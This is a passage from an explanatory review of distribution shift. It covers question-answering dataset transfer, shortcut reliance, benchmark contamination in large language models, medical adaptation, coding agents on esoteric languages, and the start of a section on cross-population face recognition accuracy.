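| SQuAD 2.0 | 75.6 | 46.7 | 41.1 |
| TriviaQA | 49.8 | 58.7 | 10.5 |
| NewsQA | 52.1 | 38.4 | 60.1 |

Each row shows one model's scores on different tests, and each column shows different models' scores on the same test. In the first row, the SQuAD model scores 34.5 points lower on NewsQA than on SQuAD. But even the model trained on NewsQA scores only 60.1 there, 15.5 points below the SQuAD model's score on SQuAD. The other 19 points are the gap between the two models on NewsQA. This gap better measures what the SQuAD model loses by not having trained on NewsQA, because both models are scored on the same test.

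By this measure, the SQuAD model keeps 68% of the NewsQA model's score on NewsQA, and the TriviaQA model keeps only 17%. On SQuAD, the NewsQA model keeps 69% of the SQuAD model's score, but that figure is misleading because some SQuAD questions are unanswerable, and a model gets full marks on those by declining to answer. When Sen and Saffari deleted the whole text of every question, the SQuAD model still scored 49.5, mainly because of its success on unanswerable questions. The NewsQA model scored barely higher, 52.1, with the full questions.

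Scores that include unanswerable questions also depend on how readily a model abstains. *Know What You Don't Know* (2018), which introduced SQuAD 2.0, describes models that abstain when their estimated probability of "no answer" exceeds a threshold tuned on the development set. It also notes that the share of unanswerable questions differed between training and test, which is the same label shift as in the help-desk example. A model can lose points on a new dataset by abstaining too often or too rarely, even if it finds answers as well as before.

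Sen and Saffari also found signs that their five models used shortcuts. More of the models answered a question correctly when many of its words also appeared in the passage. But for unanswerable questions, more overlap went with fewer correct responses, as one would expect if the models were matching words.

Their test of negation shows how a model can seem to understand a question when it is using a shortcut. They turned each question into its negative, so that "Who was the Norse leader" became "Who wasn't the Norse leader", and checked how often the models still gave the original answer. The model trained on Natural Questions, a dataset of real Google searches, mostly did, and its F1 against the original answers fell only from 73.5 to 68.9. The SQuAD model's F1 fell from 75.6 to 2.0, as if it had understood the negation. However, 85% of the SQuAD training questions containing "n't" had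 no answer, because of the habits of the people who wrote the dataset's unanswerable questions. The model could simply have learned to give no answer when a question contained a negative.

### Passages, questions and skills

Question-answering datasets differ in several ways at once, and Talmor and Berant (2019), in *MultiQA*, tried to find out which differences matter. They used ten datasets, taking 75,000 training examples from each of the large ones so that size could not explain the results. On average, the best model trained on another dataset scored 31.5% lower on exact match than a model trained on the dataset being tested.

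Models transferred much better between similar datasets. SearchQA pairs questions from the quiz show *Jeopardy!* with snippets from Google search results. A BERT model trained on it scored 53.2% exact match on a version of TriviaQA that also uses Google snippets, compared with 60.7% for a model trained on that version. On SQuAD, the SearchQA model scored 23.3%, compared with 78.0% for a model trained on SQuAD. A model trained on NewsQA scored 60.4% on SQuAD, probably because both datasets ask about facts stated in a single document.

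TriviaQA allowed a cleaner test because Talmor and Berant had three sets of passages for the same questions: Google snippets, Bing snippets and Wikipedia pages. A model trained on Google snippets scored 53.6% on Bing snippets, about the same as the 53.1% of a model trained on Bing snippets. A model trained on Wikipedia pages scored 48.4% on Google snippets, 12 points below the model trained on Google snippets. Scores therefore fell when the kind of text changed, but not when only the search engine did.

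The wording of questions can matter even more. WikiHop's questions are database relations between two things, not ordinary sentences, and no model trained on another dataset scored above 12.6% on it. After further training on at most 15,000 WikiHop examples, the same kind of model scored about 50%. Talmor and Berant concluded that the unfamiliar question language caused the low scores, rather than a weakness in the model. A third difference is the skill needed to answer the questions. Models trained on other datasets did badly on DROP, which requires reasoning about quantities, but even a model trained on DROP's own extractive questions scored only 17.9%.

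A model sometimes does better on a dataset when it is trained on a different one. CQ, a collection of Google queries, has only about 1,300 training questions. On CQ, a BERT model trained on those questions scored 30.8%, while one trained on 75,000 TriviaQA questions with Google snippets scored 35.4%.

### Changing only the source of the text

These comparisons also mix the effect of new text with that of different annotation. Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020) point out in *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models* that human F1 differs by 10 points between SQuAD and NewsQA, so some of the difference in model scores may come from how the answers were annotated. They therefore built four new test sets by repeating SQuAD's procedure on other text: different Wikipedia articles, *New York Times* articles, Reddit posts and Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products.

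The researchers used SQuAD's original instructions, worker qualifications and screen layout, and paid workers the same hourly rate, adjusted for inflation. They also matched SQuAD's passage lengths and cleaned the data in the same way. Each set had about 7,900 to 10,100 questions. They then ran more than 100 models from SQuAD's public ranking, exactly as other researchers had submitted them.

Let S be the original test sample, from distribution D, and S′ a new sample from distribution D′. With L for a model's loss, the difference between its two test results has three parts:

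L_S − L_S′ = (L_S − L_D) + (L_D − L_D′) + (L_D′ − L_S′)

The first part is the adaptivity gap. After years of competition on one test set, developers may have chosen models that happen to suit its questions. The second is the distribution gap, which is the effect of the shift from D to D′. The third is random variation in the new sample, which is small with thousands of questions. The new Wikipedia set is a control because the old and new distributions, D and D′, are nearly the same. A large fall in scores there would point to overuse of the old test set or an accidental change in the procedure.

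| New test set | Average fall in F1, models | Fall in F1, people |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| *New York Times* | 3.8 | 0.1 |
| Reddit | 14.0 | 2.9 |
| Amazon reviews | 17.4 | 3.0 |

Scores on the control changed very little, so neither overuse of the old test set nor a flaw in the copied procedure can explain the drops of 14 and 17 points. The remaining explanation is a change in the text and in the questions people chose to ask about it. The marking rules stayed the same, so this is close to the covariate shift defined earlier.

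The human scores rule out another explanation, that answers about Reddit posts and reviews are more ambiguous. Graduate students and postdocs on the research team answered about 1,000 questions from each set, after practising on 500 training questions with the reference answers available. They scored 95.1 on SQuAD, well above the 86.8 of the crowdworkers in the original SQuAD paper, and 92.1 on the Amazon reviews. XLNet, the best model at the time, also scored 95.1 on SQuAD but only 81.7 on the Amazon reviews. People with this much practice are a demanding standard, but they practised only on Wikipedia passages and their skill still carried over to other kinds of text.

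Miller and colleagues next checked whether scores fell just because the new sets contained more of the hard kinds of question. In samples of 192 questions, 8.3% of SQuAD's required world knowledge to connect the question's wording with the passage, compared with 20.3% of Reddit's and 18.8% of Amazon's. The team reweighted each model's score on each kind of question by how common that kind was in the new set, but this explained virtually none of the fall. Reweighting by answer type, or by how far the question's grammar differed from that of the answer sentence, explained only a small part. The models must therefore have done worse on questions of the same kind, and the researchers could not say why.

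Models that scored higher on SQuAD generally scored higher on the new test sets too, but a model could still do unexpectedly badly on one of them. XLNet did well on the new Wikipedia set, but on the *New York Times* articles it fell by nearly 10 F1 points and 40 exact match points, far more than similar models.

A change of subject within one dataset can have a smaller effect. Niu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Generalize for Cross-domain QA*, trained a model on one part of the CausalQA dataset (consumer, industrial or technology) and tested it on another. Its F1 score ranged from 7.6 points lower to 1.4 points higher than when it was trained on the part used for testing.

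### Training on several datasets

One remedy is to train on more kinds of data. Talmor and Berant mixed 15,000 examples from each of five datasets, keeping the total at 75,000. On new datasets, the resulting model scored only 3.7% below the best single-dataset model on average. That small loss is worth accepting because a developer usually can't know in advance which single dataset would be best. Raising the total from 37,000 to 375,000 examples improved scores on new datasets by 26% on average, though the score on DROP rose only from 6.3% to 11.3%.

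*MRQA 2019 Shared Task* (Fisch, Talmor and colleagues, 2019) describes a public competition that tested the idea on a larger scale. The organisers converted 18 datasets to one span-marking format. Teams could train on six of them, including SQuAD, NewsQA and TriviaQA. They received small development sets for another six, and the last six stayed secret until the final evaluation. The organisers' baseline, a large version of BERT, averaged an F1 of 76.3 on the six training datasets and 61.8 on the other twelve. The winner, a Baidu system called D-Net, scored 84.1 and 72.5.

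D-Net scored 10.7 points higher than the baseline on the held-out datasets, but the gap between familiar and unfamiliar data narrowed only from 14.5 points to 11.6. The gap is a rough measure because the held-out datasets vary so much in difficulty. The baseline scored 84.7 on a held-out dataset of template questions about single sentences and 41.4 on another drawn from English exams for Chinese high-school students.

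Fisch and colleagues also tested how much a little target data would help by fine-tuning the baseline on each of the six development sets, which had between 674 and 2,948 questions. This raised its average score by 4.6 points, but it overtook D-Net on only one dataset, the template questions, even though D-Net had not been trained on any of the six. D-Net's advantage came at least partly from better pretrained networks. The three highest-scoring systems all used XLNet, and D-Net combined it with a second network.

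Training on several datasets did not reliably make models robust, however. Miller and colleagues tested competition entries trained this way on their new test sets. The best entry, Apple's Delphi, beat every SQuAD-only model on the Reddit and Amazon sets. The scores of many others fell about as much as those of SQuAD-only models that had done similarly well on SQuAD, and all the entries scored well below people.

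### Training across answer formats

Models that answer by marking a span of the passage cannot use training data in which the answer is "yes", a choice from a list or a freely written phrase. T5 can, because it takes text as input and writes text as output. In *UNIFIEDQA*, Khashabi, Min and colleagues (2020) trained one T5 model with 11 billion parameters on eight datasets that covered spans and these three other formats. The input was the question, followed by any answer options and any passage, and the model had to infer which kind of answer was expected. For comparison, the team trained four other models, each on the datasets of one format, and tested all five on twelve new datasets.

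UnifiedQA averaged 60.7, and the best expert averaged 45.8. That comparison flatters UnifiedQA, because each expert also took tests in formats it had never met. The yes/no expert, for instance, scored 0.6 on NewsQA. If one instead picks the expert in the right format for each dataset, the experts average 59.2. Most of UnifiedQA's advantage was therefore the convenience of having one model for every format. The small remaining difference conceals large ones in both directions:

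| New dataset | Format | UnifiedQA | Expert in that format |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsQA | Span | 58.9 | 58.7 |
| Quoref | Span | 63.5 | 64.7 |
| ROPES | Span | 67.0 | 43.4 |
| CommonsenseQA | Multiple choice | 76.2 | 75.9 |
| MultiRC | Yes/no | 59.9 | 91.7 |

UnifiedQA beat all four experts on nine of the twelve datasets. The exceptions were MultiRC, Quoref and a version of Quoref with altered questions. Khashabi and colleagues explain that an expert does better only when its training data closely resemble the new dataset, as SQuAD resembles Quoref. This cannot be the whole reason, because the highest score on Quoref, 68.2, came from the expert in freely written answers, not the one trained on SQuAD. The best earlier model trained on Quoref itself had scored 86.1, so a specialist was better still for a user with enough data from the target dataset.

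In tests that left out one training dataset at a time, UnifiedQA benefited most from datasets that supplied a kind of question the others lacked. Only SQuAD 2.0 had unanswerable questions, and leaving it out of training lowered the model's score on that dataset from 89.6 to 47.3. Average performance hardly changed when the original SQuAD, which largely duplicates SQuAD 2.0, was left out.

*UNIFIEDQA-v2* (Khashabi, Kordi and Hajishirzi, 2022) raised the number of training datasets from eight to twenty. Average scores on new datasets rose by 1.7 to 4.5 points, depending on model size, and by 3.0 points for the largest model. Specialists still scored higher on several datasets. On ReCoRD, for example, the largest generalist scored 76.1, while a specialist with less than a twentieth as many parameters scored 91.2. The paper leaves open whether the gains from adding datasets reflect better understanding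 or "mere memorizing of common questions," which can raise scores on weak tests.

### Whether the tests expose shortcuts

Researchers often take a good score on an unfamiliar dataset as evidence that a model does not depend on shortcuts. *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption on ten models trained only on SQuAD, including five of the most downloaded question-answering models on the sharing site Hugging Face.

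They ranked the models by exact match on each of five other datasets, and then by reliance on five known shortcuts, such as choosing text near words from the question, or choosing the first person named in the passage when the question begins with "who". To measure reliance on a shortcut, they split SQuAD's validation questions by whether the shortcut can solve them, and calculated the relative drop in accuracy from the solvable questions to the rest. For example, a model that answers 90% of the solvable questions correctly and 81% of the rest has a drop of 10%.

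If unfamiliar datasets expose shortcuts, the two rankings should agree. Štefánik and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's τ. Without ties, τ is the share of the ten models' 45 pairs that both rankings order the same way, minus the share they order in opposite ways. It is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The researchers also trained a new model on each dataset and measured its average reliance on the same shortcuts.

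| Dataset | τ with the shortcut ranking | Pairs in the same order | Average drop for a model trained on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.81 | 91% | 15.3% |
| AdversarialQA | 0.76 | 88% | 2.8% |
| NewsQA | 0.75 | 88% | 3.1% |
| SQuAD (in-distribution) | 0.70 | 85% | 3.2% |
| SearchQA | 0.25 | 63% | 16.2% |
| Natural Questions | 0.09 | 55% | 3.2% |

Ranking the models by their scores on Natural Questions put pairs of models in the right order hardly more often than chance, while ranking them by their scores on held-out SQuAD questions did far better. A developer choosing by Natural Questions scores would have picked a T5 model with an average drop of 4.65%, although an ELECTRA model in the same group had an average drop of 3.61% and also scored higher on SQuAD.

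With only ten models, small differences in τ could be due to chance. For unrelated rankings of ten items, τ has a standard deviation of about 0.25, so these results are not enough to show that TriviaQA is a better test than SQuAD's own questions. The comparison also favors SQuAD, because the researchers measured the shortcuts on its validation set. The difference between the top four datasets and Natural Questions is much harder to explain by chance.

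Some tests may be weak because different datasets contain the same shortcuts, so a model that relies on them can still score well. The last column partly supports this, since every model relied on some of SQuAD's shortcuts whichever dataset it had trained on. The figures for TriviaQA and SearchQA may be inflated, because models trained on those datasets are less accurate on SQuAD, so the same absolute drop is a larger share of their accuracy. But shared shortcuts do not explain which tests work, since training on TriviaQA produced one of the most shortcut-prone models, yet testing on it gave the ranking that agreed best. Štefánik and colleagues suspect that the unusual formatting of SearchQA and Natural Questions makes them weaker tests, since it may reward models for handling the format.

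The drops in score measured between 2019 and 2022 are real whatever caused them, but the study weakens the inference that a model which scores well on new data doesn't rely on shortcuts. The doubt is greatest for SearchQA and Natural Questions, and the study did not examine the twelve held-out MRQA datasets. The main strength of the test sets by Miller and colleagues, that they follow SQuAD's method, is also a limitation. Their workers wrote questions while looking at the passage, and people who do this tend to reuse its words. A model that relies on those repeated words could do well on all four sets and still fail users who ask questions before seeing the text.

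## Have large language models removed the problem in question answering?

Older question-answering models often performed worse on datasets other than the one they were trained on. Large language models have much less of this problem on ordinary datasets, largely because their training data already cover that kind of question. They still fail on material that their training data cover poorly, and people who did not build the models often cannot tell which material that is.

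The models of 2019 to 2022 learned question answering from at most twenty datasets. A large language model first learns to predict text from a large part of the web. After this pretraining, developers train it on instructions paired with good responses, and then on people's preferences between responses. SQuAD's Wikipedia passages and public questions are on the web, so SQuAD is not a new domain for such a model, and some of its questions may be in the training data word for word.

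Because these models train in several stages, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models*, define "out-of-distribution" (OOD) separately for each one. An input is OOD for stage k when it is unlikely under Dₖ, the distribution of that stage's training data, for example when its probability is below a chosen threshold. A coding request in an unusual format can be familiar from pretraining but OOD for the instruction stage. If the model fails on it, the cause is the format, and more knowledge of programming would not help. The definition rarely settles a particular case because someone has to choose the threshold and estimate probabilities under data that are often secret.

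### Contamination

Contamination is the presence of test questions, or close versions of them, in a model's training data. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists the common ways this happens. Web crawlers pick up the benchmark's files, or blog posts and teaching materials that discuss its questions. Developers may also include similar questions in their instruction data, and some deliberately add test questions to raise a model's score.

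Suppose a model answers 70% of new questions correctly. If 30% of a test's questions leaked into the model's training data and it answers 95% of those correctly, it will score 0.7 × 70% + 0.3 × 95% = 77.5%. That score overstates its accuracy on new questions by 7.5 percentage points.

Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, describe the main ways to detect contamination:

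- Search the training data for runs of words that also occur in the test. This requires access to the data and misses paraphrases.
- Check whether the model assigns suspiciously high probabilities to the exact wording of a test question.
- Plant a unique string in the test files and see whether the model can later reproduce it.
- Compare the model's score on the original questions with its score on reworded or newly written ones.

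*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) reports that a review of 55 studies found no method consistently reliable across types of contamination, levels of access to the model and stages of training.

### Reworded test questions in an open training set

In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) could look for contamination directly because the developers of the language model Olmo 3 publish its training data. They searched for semantic duplicates, training examples that are worded differently from a test question but teach a model how to solve it. They computed embeddings for about 260 gigabytes of text, consisting of all the post-training data and a 1% sample of the pretraining data. They then retrieved the closest matches to each test question and used another language model to identify the duplicates.

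Every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, had at least one semantic duplicate, as did 76% of problems from the programming-contest site CodeForces. The post-training data also contained, word for word, about half of the test set of ZebraLogic, a collection of logic puzzles. The Olmo team had filtered its data, but such filters look for matching text. When Spiesberger and colleagues combined several developers' published filters with other standard methods, they removed 10.87% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.57% of the MBPP ones.

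The judge wrongly accepted up to 5.5% of the pairs that the researchers considered different. With 100 candidates per problem, an error rate that high would produce at least one false duplicate for nearly every problem. But about 40% of the closest matches for MBPP were duplicates, far more than such errors could explain. The CodeForces figure depends more on a second model that rechecked the accepted pairs. A duplicate also doesn't mean that anyone leaked the test. One MBPP exercise is to write a function that flattens a nested list, and any broad sample of code will contain many of those.

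To test how duplicates affect scores, the team then fine-tuned Olmo 3 on duplicates of half the questions in MuSR, which asks about invented stories such as murder mysteries, and tested it on both halves. On the half with no duplicates in the training data, accuracy rose from 66.0% to between 86% and 88%. On TrueDetective, another test with detective stories, it stayed near 28%. Spiesberger and colleagues call this pattern shallow generalization, meaning that the model improves on new questions from the same benchmark but not on related benchmarks. The TrueDetective result is weak evidence that the improvement doesn't extend to related benchmarks, because even before fine-tuning the model scored little better than random guessing, which would get about 24%. Results differed on other benchmarks. Semantic duplicates did not help on unseen ZebraLogic puzzles, while duplicates of MBPP exercises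 also raised accuracy on HumanEval, a different set of Python problems, from 55.3% to 67.0%.

In a further experiment, the researchers included four semantic duplicates of each question in one half of MuSR per 10,000 training examples, the rate they had estimated for MBPP. Olmo 3 and two Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba then scored 9.9 to 11.4 points higher on the other half than after training without duplicates. The rate may be too high for a test like MuSR, because short Python exercises like MBPP's are far more common online than MuSR's puzzles, and the researchers found no natural duplicates of MuSR in the Olmo data they searched. But because accuracy also rose on questions without duplicates, removing the leaked questions from any test and scoring the rest would not remove the inflation.

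### How much contamination distorts comparisons

Singh (2026), in *LeakScale*, measured the effect of exposure to test answers, using 2,048 small programming tasks that no model could have seen before. Each task had four possible answers, and the correct one was arbitrary, so a model that had not been given it could only guess. For each of two models and two programming settings, Singh trained a pair of adapters (small sets of extra parameters), each on the answers to a different half of the tasks, so that every task was scored both with and without exposure. Exposure raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 points, from about 25%. The gain was almost the same after Singh reworded the tasks, and 2.8 to 5.6 points remained after a deeper change to the names and layout of the data. Comparing scores on original and reworded questions can therefore miss contamination.

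Xiao and Cheng used that comparison to test whether contamination changes which model looks best, with results from 47 public models, mostly from 2023 and 2024, on four benchmarks. As a check, they also examined models that other researchers had deliberately trained on the test questions. Those models scored 18.7 points higher on the original wording than on paraphrases, after a correction for paraphrases being harder. Among the public models, rankings on the original questions and on the paraphrases had a correlation of 0.997, and no model moved more than three places. The correlation was still 0.972 when newly written questions replaced the paraphrases.

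Someone choosing among those 47 models could therefore have trusted the ranking. The study is less clear about whether the scores themselves were too high, because Xiao and Cheng subtracted the gap they found in a clean Llama 2 model, and their result therefore excludes any inflation that Llama 2 shared with the others.

### General models against medical ones

Contamination makes performance hard to measure, but it does not show that the models are useless on new questions. Spiesberger and colleagues discuss a fundamental objection to their own project, namely that developers may not need OOD generalization if they can bring every common task into the training distribution. They accept that this may work in practice, but want developers who rely on it to say so openly. They also doubt that even perfect interpolation between training examples would be equivalent to OOD generalization.

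There is good evidence that broadly trained models can do well across many subjects. GPT-5-thinking-nano, a small model, scored 91% on MMLU before the typos, answering questions in dozens of academic and professional subjects. A stricter test is whether a general model can match one that developers have adapted to a specialist field. Several studies in medicine compare an adapted model with the model its developers started from.

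In *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, Jeong, Garg and colleagues (2024) compared seven medical language models with the models they were adapted from. For each model and dataset, they tried up to 110 combinations of prompt format and worked examples and kept the one that did best on validation questions. With three worked examples in the prompt, the medical model was significantly better in 12.1% of comparisons and significantly worse in 38.2%, and the rest were statistical ties. They also showed that using one fixed prompt for both models and ignoring chance variation made medical adaptation look better than it was. *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, 2024), a longer version with ten medical models, reports results on questions about clinical notes, where the medical models won 26.7% of comparisons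 and lost 56.7%.

Newer comparisons between general models and their medically adapted versions favour adaptation. *Domain Fine-Tuning vs. Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (Buskila, 2026) compared Google's Gemma 3 with its medical version, MedGemma, on 1,273 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. For *Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap*, Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues (2026) trained three general models further on 5.1 billion words of German medical text. They then merged each adapted model with its original to restore its ability to follow instructions, which the extra training had weakened.

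| Starting model | Parameters | Test | General version | Medical version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 4 billion | US exam questions | 46.4% | 53.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 7 billion | German medical questions | 49.7% | 56.5% |
| Qwen2.5 | 7 billion | German medical questions | 59.1% | 65.3% |
| Mistral Small | 24 billion | German medical questions | 71.9% | 74.9% |

Several differences could explain why these results look better than the 2024 results. Buskila used the same prompt for both models, which Jeong and colleagues had warned against, but the gain of 6.8 points is probably too large for that alone to explain. MedGemma is also a newer model, and German medical text may fill a gap that English medical text did not.

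In the table, the largest model gains least from adaptation, and size matters more than specialization. The general 24-billion-parameter model scored 6.7 points higher on average than the best adapted 7-billion-parameter one. Newer general models can also outscore adapted ones without being larger. In *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026), adaptation improved MedGemma and another small medical model by about 17% and 20% over their starting models, but Qwen3-8B, which had no medical adaptation, had the best average score. A hospital that must run a small model on its own computers may still gain from a medical one. A user who can choose a larger or newer general model will often gain more from that, at least on exam questions, which are only a rough guide to clinical work.

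### What the web does not cover well

The problem is clearest with events that happen after training. Zhao's proof with two possible worlds applies directly, because a model trained before an election and working on its own will name the same winner regardless of who wins. Private documents raise the same difficulty.

Rare facts are a less clear-cut case. The training data may contain them, but like rare groups, they have little effect on the average loss. LeakScale gives some idea of how weakly a model can learn an arbitrary fact. Singh trained the adapters on each answer 64 times, in two formats, and they still chose correctly in only 28% to 36% of attempts. However, Singh ran the adapters at less than half strength, so ordinary training might do better.

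Models can do worse in another language even when the subject stays the same. In *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, most models struggled on a Chinese medical benchmark, but those built on Qwen, whose training data include more languages, did better. Doll and colleagues found that BioMistral, a medical model adapted mainly on English text, scored lower on three of four German medical tests than a general Mistral model of the same size. BioMistral started from an earlier version of Mistral, so its English data may not be the only cause. Chinese and German both have plenty of text online. Models probably do worse in languages with little text, and there is less data for adapting models to those languages.

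Rewording questions can also lower scores without changing the subject, as the typo experiments showed, so a lower score on reworded questions does not prove memorization. In Xiao and Cheng's data, uncontaminated models lost about 21 points on paraphrased questions from HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose the right ending for a passage. The benchmark's wrong endings are deliberately misleading, and paraphrasing made the questions harder for every model.

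### A controlled probe with unusual programming languages

Programming allows a cleaner comparison than question answering, because the same problem can be set in different languages. For *EsoLang-Bench*, Sharma and Chopra (2026) wrote 80 problems, from adding two numbers to finding the longest increasing subsequence, and tested models on them in ordinary languages and in five esoteric ones, invented as curiosities. Brainfuck has eight commands, and a Whitespace program contains only spaces, tabs and line breaks. The code-sharing site GitHub has more than 300 times as many projects tagged with Python as with Brainfuck, and over 60,000 times as many as with Shakespeare, a language whose programs read like plays.

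A problem counted as solved only if the program passed all six tests. The best models solved all 80 problems in Python and JavaScript. In the esoteric languages, no model solved more than 11.2%, and none solved any problem above the easiest of four difficulty levels. The prompt included the full documentation of each language, and adding three solved examples raised scores by only 0.8 points on average. The best result came from giving a model the interpreter's output and letting it revise its program up to five times.

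The gap closed within months for the strongest systems. In March 2026 the benchmark's website, *EsoLang-Bench*, gave 13.8% on Brainfuck as the best result for a coding agent, a system that lets a model edit files and run programs. Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026), in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, then tested six agents on the same problems in four of the languages. Each agent worked through all 80 problems in one session, could run its programs as often as it liked, and had three attempts at the hidden tests for each problem. Two models took part in both studies:

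| Language | GitHub projects | GPT-5.4, documentation only | GPT-5.4, agent | Kimi K2.5, documentation only | Kimi K2.5, agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brainfuck | 2,028 | 2.5% | 98.8% | 0% | 5.0% |
| Whitespace | 125 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 31.3% |
| Befunge-98 | 86 | 2.5% | 100% | 2.5% | 6.3% |
| Shakespeare | 11 | 2.5% | 100% | 1.2% | 2.5% |

GPT-5.4 appears in both columns, so a new model trained on more Brainfuck cannot explain the rise. The agent often avoided writing Brainfuck by hand. It turned the unfamiliar task into a familiar one by writing Python programs that produced the Brainfuck code, then tested the results and reused the working parts on later problems. Claude Opus 4.6 did the same and averaged 86.9% over the four languages. When Sharma and colleagues banned these programs, GPT-5.4 solved 29 of the 80 Brainfuck problems, down from 79, and Opus 4.6 solved 27, down from 64.

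The benchmark also makes it difficult to separate the effect of scarce training data from that of language design, because its languages are rare and their inventors made them hard to use. Whitespace has far fewer GitHub projects than Brainfuck, yet the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 81.3% of the problems in Whitespace and 5.0% in Brainfuck. For agents, the design of the language seems to matter at least as much as its rarity.

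Scores on familiar material did not predict which agents would do well on the esoteric languages. Kimi K2.5 scored 76.8% and GPT-5.4 78.2% on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of repairing real Python projects, but they averaged 11.3% and 99.7%, respectively, on the esoteric languages.

### Retrieval and tools

Wang and colleagues argue that systems of this kind provide what earlier remedies for distribution shift lack. Most of those remedies adjust the model, either during training or when it receives new data. They propose that some inputs lie beyond a "parameter coverage ceiling", meaning that no practical adjustment of the parameters would bring the expected error below a chosen tolerance. They identify two kinds: questions that depend on information missing from both the training data and the new inputs, such as recent events, and questions that require exact computation, such as multiplying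 very long numbers. A search engine can supply the missing information, and a calculator can do the computation.

The argument is sound for missing information, for the same reason as in the election example. It is weaker for computation, where the paper relies mainly on experiments in which networks failed and only suggests that a formal limit exists. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the proposition that outside resources extend what a system can do is true by design. But the evidence is mixed on whether actual models use those resources well.

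Retrieval (finding relevant passages and adding them to the prompt) gave no significant gain in Buskila's experiment. Gemma 3 went from 46.4% to 47.3%, and MedGemma from 53.3% to 51.4%. Buskila suggests that exam questions require reasoning more than single facts, that the retrieved explanations were not authoritative, and that a model with 4 billion parameters may be too small to use them well. In *MedMeta* (2026), models had to write the conclusions of medical reviews that combine many studies. MedGemma did better than Gemma when both relied on memory, but the two did not differ significantly once both had source material. Retrieval can therefore replace some specialist training when the passages contain the necessary information. That information is not always enough, since models given complete documentation for the esoteric languages still failed until they could run and test their programs.

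The coding agents are the best evidence for the general position, although they do not meet the paper's definition of an agentic system. Under that definition, a system must diagnose how an input differs from its training data, choose among several responses, act outside the model and check the result. At least one of the available responses must change the model's parameters, and the coding agents had no such option. Wang and colleagues accept that few existing systems may qualify. They also concede that tools bring new kinds of failure, such as retrieving the wrong document, but argue that people can inspect a document more easily than an error inside a model.

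Tools also help some models much more than others. Sharma and colleagues gave three weaker agents written advice on the generator strategy, which made little difference. They then added working helper code that contained no solutions to the problems. On Brainfuck, Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from solving 12 problems to 64, and GPT-5.4 mini from 5 to 53. Haiku 4.5, with the same code and interpreter, went from 4 to 7.

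## Does a face recognition model trained on one population recognise another?

A face recognition model trained on one population can recognise people from another, but usually less accurately. Giving every group an equal share of the training data narrows the gaps without closing them, and researchers disagree about what causes the remaining gaps. A gap in test accuracy may also arise because the groups' photographs differ in lighting or hairstyle, or because the testers paired the photographs differently for each group, so the gap alone does not show that the training data are responsible. Experiments are most useful when researchers know or control who is in the training data.

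### Western and East Asian algorithms

People recognise faces of their own race more accurately than faces of other races, which psychologists call the other-race effect. *An Other-Race Effect for Face Recognition Algorithms* (Phillips, Jiang and colleagues, 2011) looked for the same effect in 13 algorithms from a 2006 NIST competition. Eight came from France, Germany and the United States, and five from China, Japan and Korea. Each algorithm scored the similarity of pairs of photographs, one taken in studio lighting and the other in uncontrolled lighting, as in a corridor. The researchers put these scores on a common scale and added them up within each region, which gave one "Western" and one "East Asian" algorithm.

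The first experiment used all available pairs of people aged 18 to 35, about 3.4 million Caucasian pairs and 205,000 East Asian pairs. At the low false match rates that security systems need, the Western algorithm was more accurate on Caucasian faces and the East Asian algorithm was more accurate on East Asian faces. If one set of photographs had just been harder, both algorithms would have done worse on it.

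The second experiment used only 80 pairs, excluded pairs of different sexes, and measured accuracy over all thresholds rather than only strict ones. This time both algorithms did better on Caucasian faces, but the Western algorithm did so by a far larger margin. The 26 students who judged the same pairs also showed an other-race effect, though their accuracy varied less with the race of the faces than the algorithms' did.

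Training data are the obvious explanation, but Phillips and colleagues had no access to them. The developers' region is only a stand-in for training data, and all the developers had probably used an earlier set of images that was 70% Caucasian and 22% East Asian. *Accuracy comparison across face recognition algorithms* (Cavazos, Phillips and colleagues, 2019) describes an older experiment that controlled the training data. Early neural networks were better at identifying faces from whichever group, Asian or Caucasian, made up most of their training data. A later study of models from the early 2000s found a gap only in those that learned their features from training images, not in those with features fixed in advance.

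### Two datasets with group labels

To repeat such experiments with modern networks, researchers needed large datasets with group labels. In *Racial Faces in-the-Wild*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2018) introduced RFW, a widely used test set with about 3,000 people in each of four groups, labelled African, Asian, Caucasian and Indian. All its photographs come from MS-Celeb-1M, a large collection of celebrity pictures. The team chose Asians and Indians by the nationality listed in Freebase, an online database. For Africans and Caucasians, they used the commercial program Face++ to estimate race from the photographs and dropped anyone whose photographs did not mostly get the same estimate. They also checked some uncertain cases by hand.

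The usual test, Racial Faces in the Wild (RFW), has 6,000 pairs of photos per group. Half show the same person twice and half show two different people. Accuracy is the share of pairs the model classifies correctly, so guessing scores 50%. RFW deliberately uses difficult pairs, such as photos of two people who look alike. One model that scored 99.4% on Labeled Faces in the Wild scored 92.2% on RFW's Caucasian pairs and 84.0% on its Asian pairs.

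Wang and Deng (2019), in *Mitigate Bias in Face Recognition using Skewness-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, released a matching training set, BUPT-Balancedface. It has 1.3 million photographs of 28,000 celebrities, 7,000 from each group, and excludes everyone in RFW. They again used nationality and Face++ for the labels. MS-Celeb-1M did not have enough Asians and Indians, so they downloaded more photographs of both through Google.

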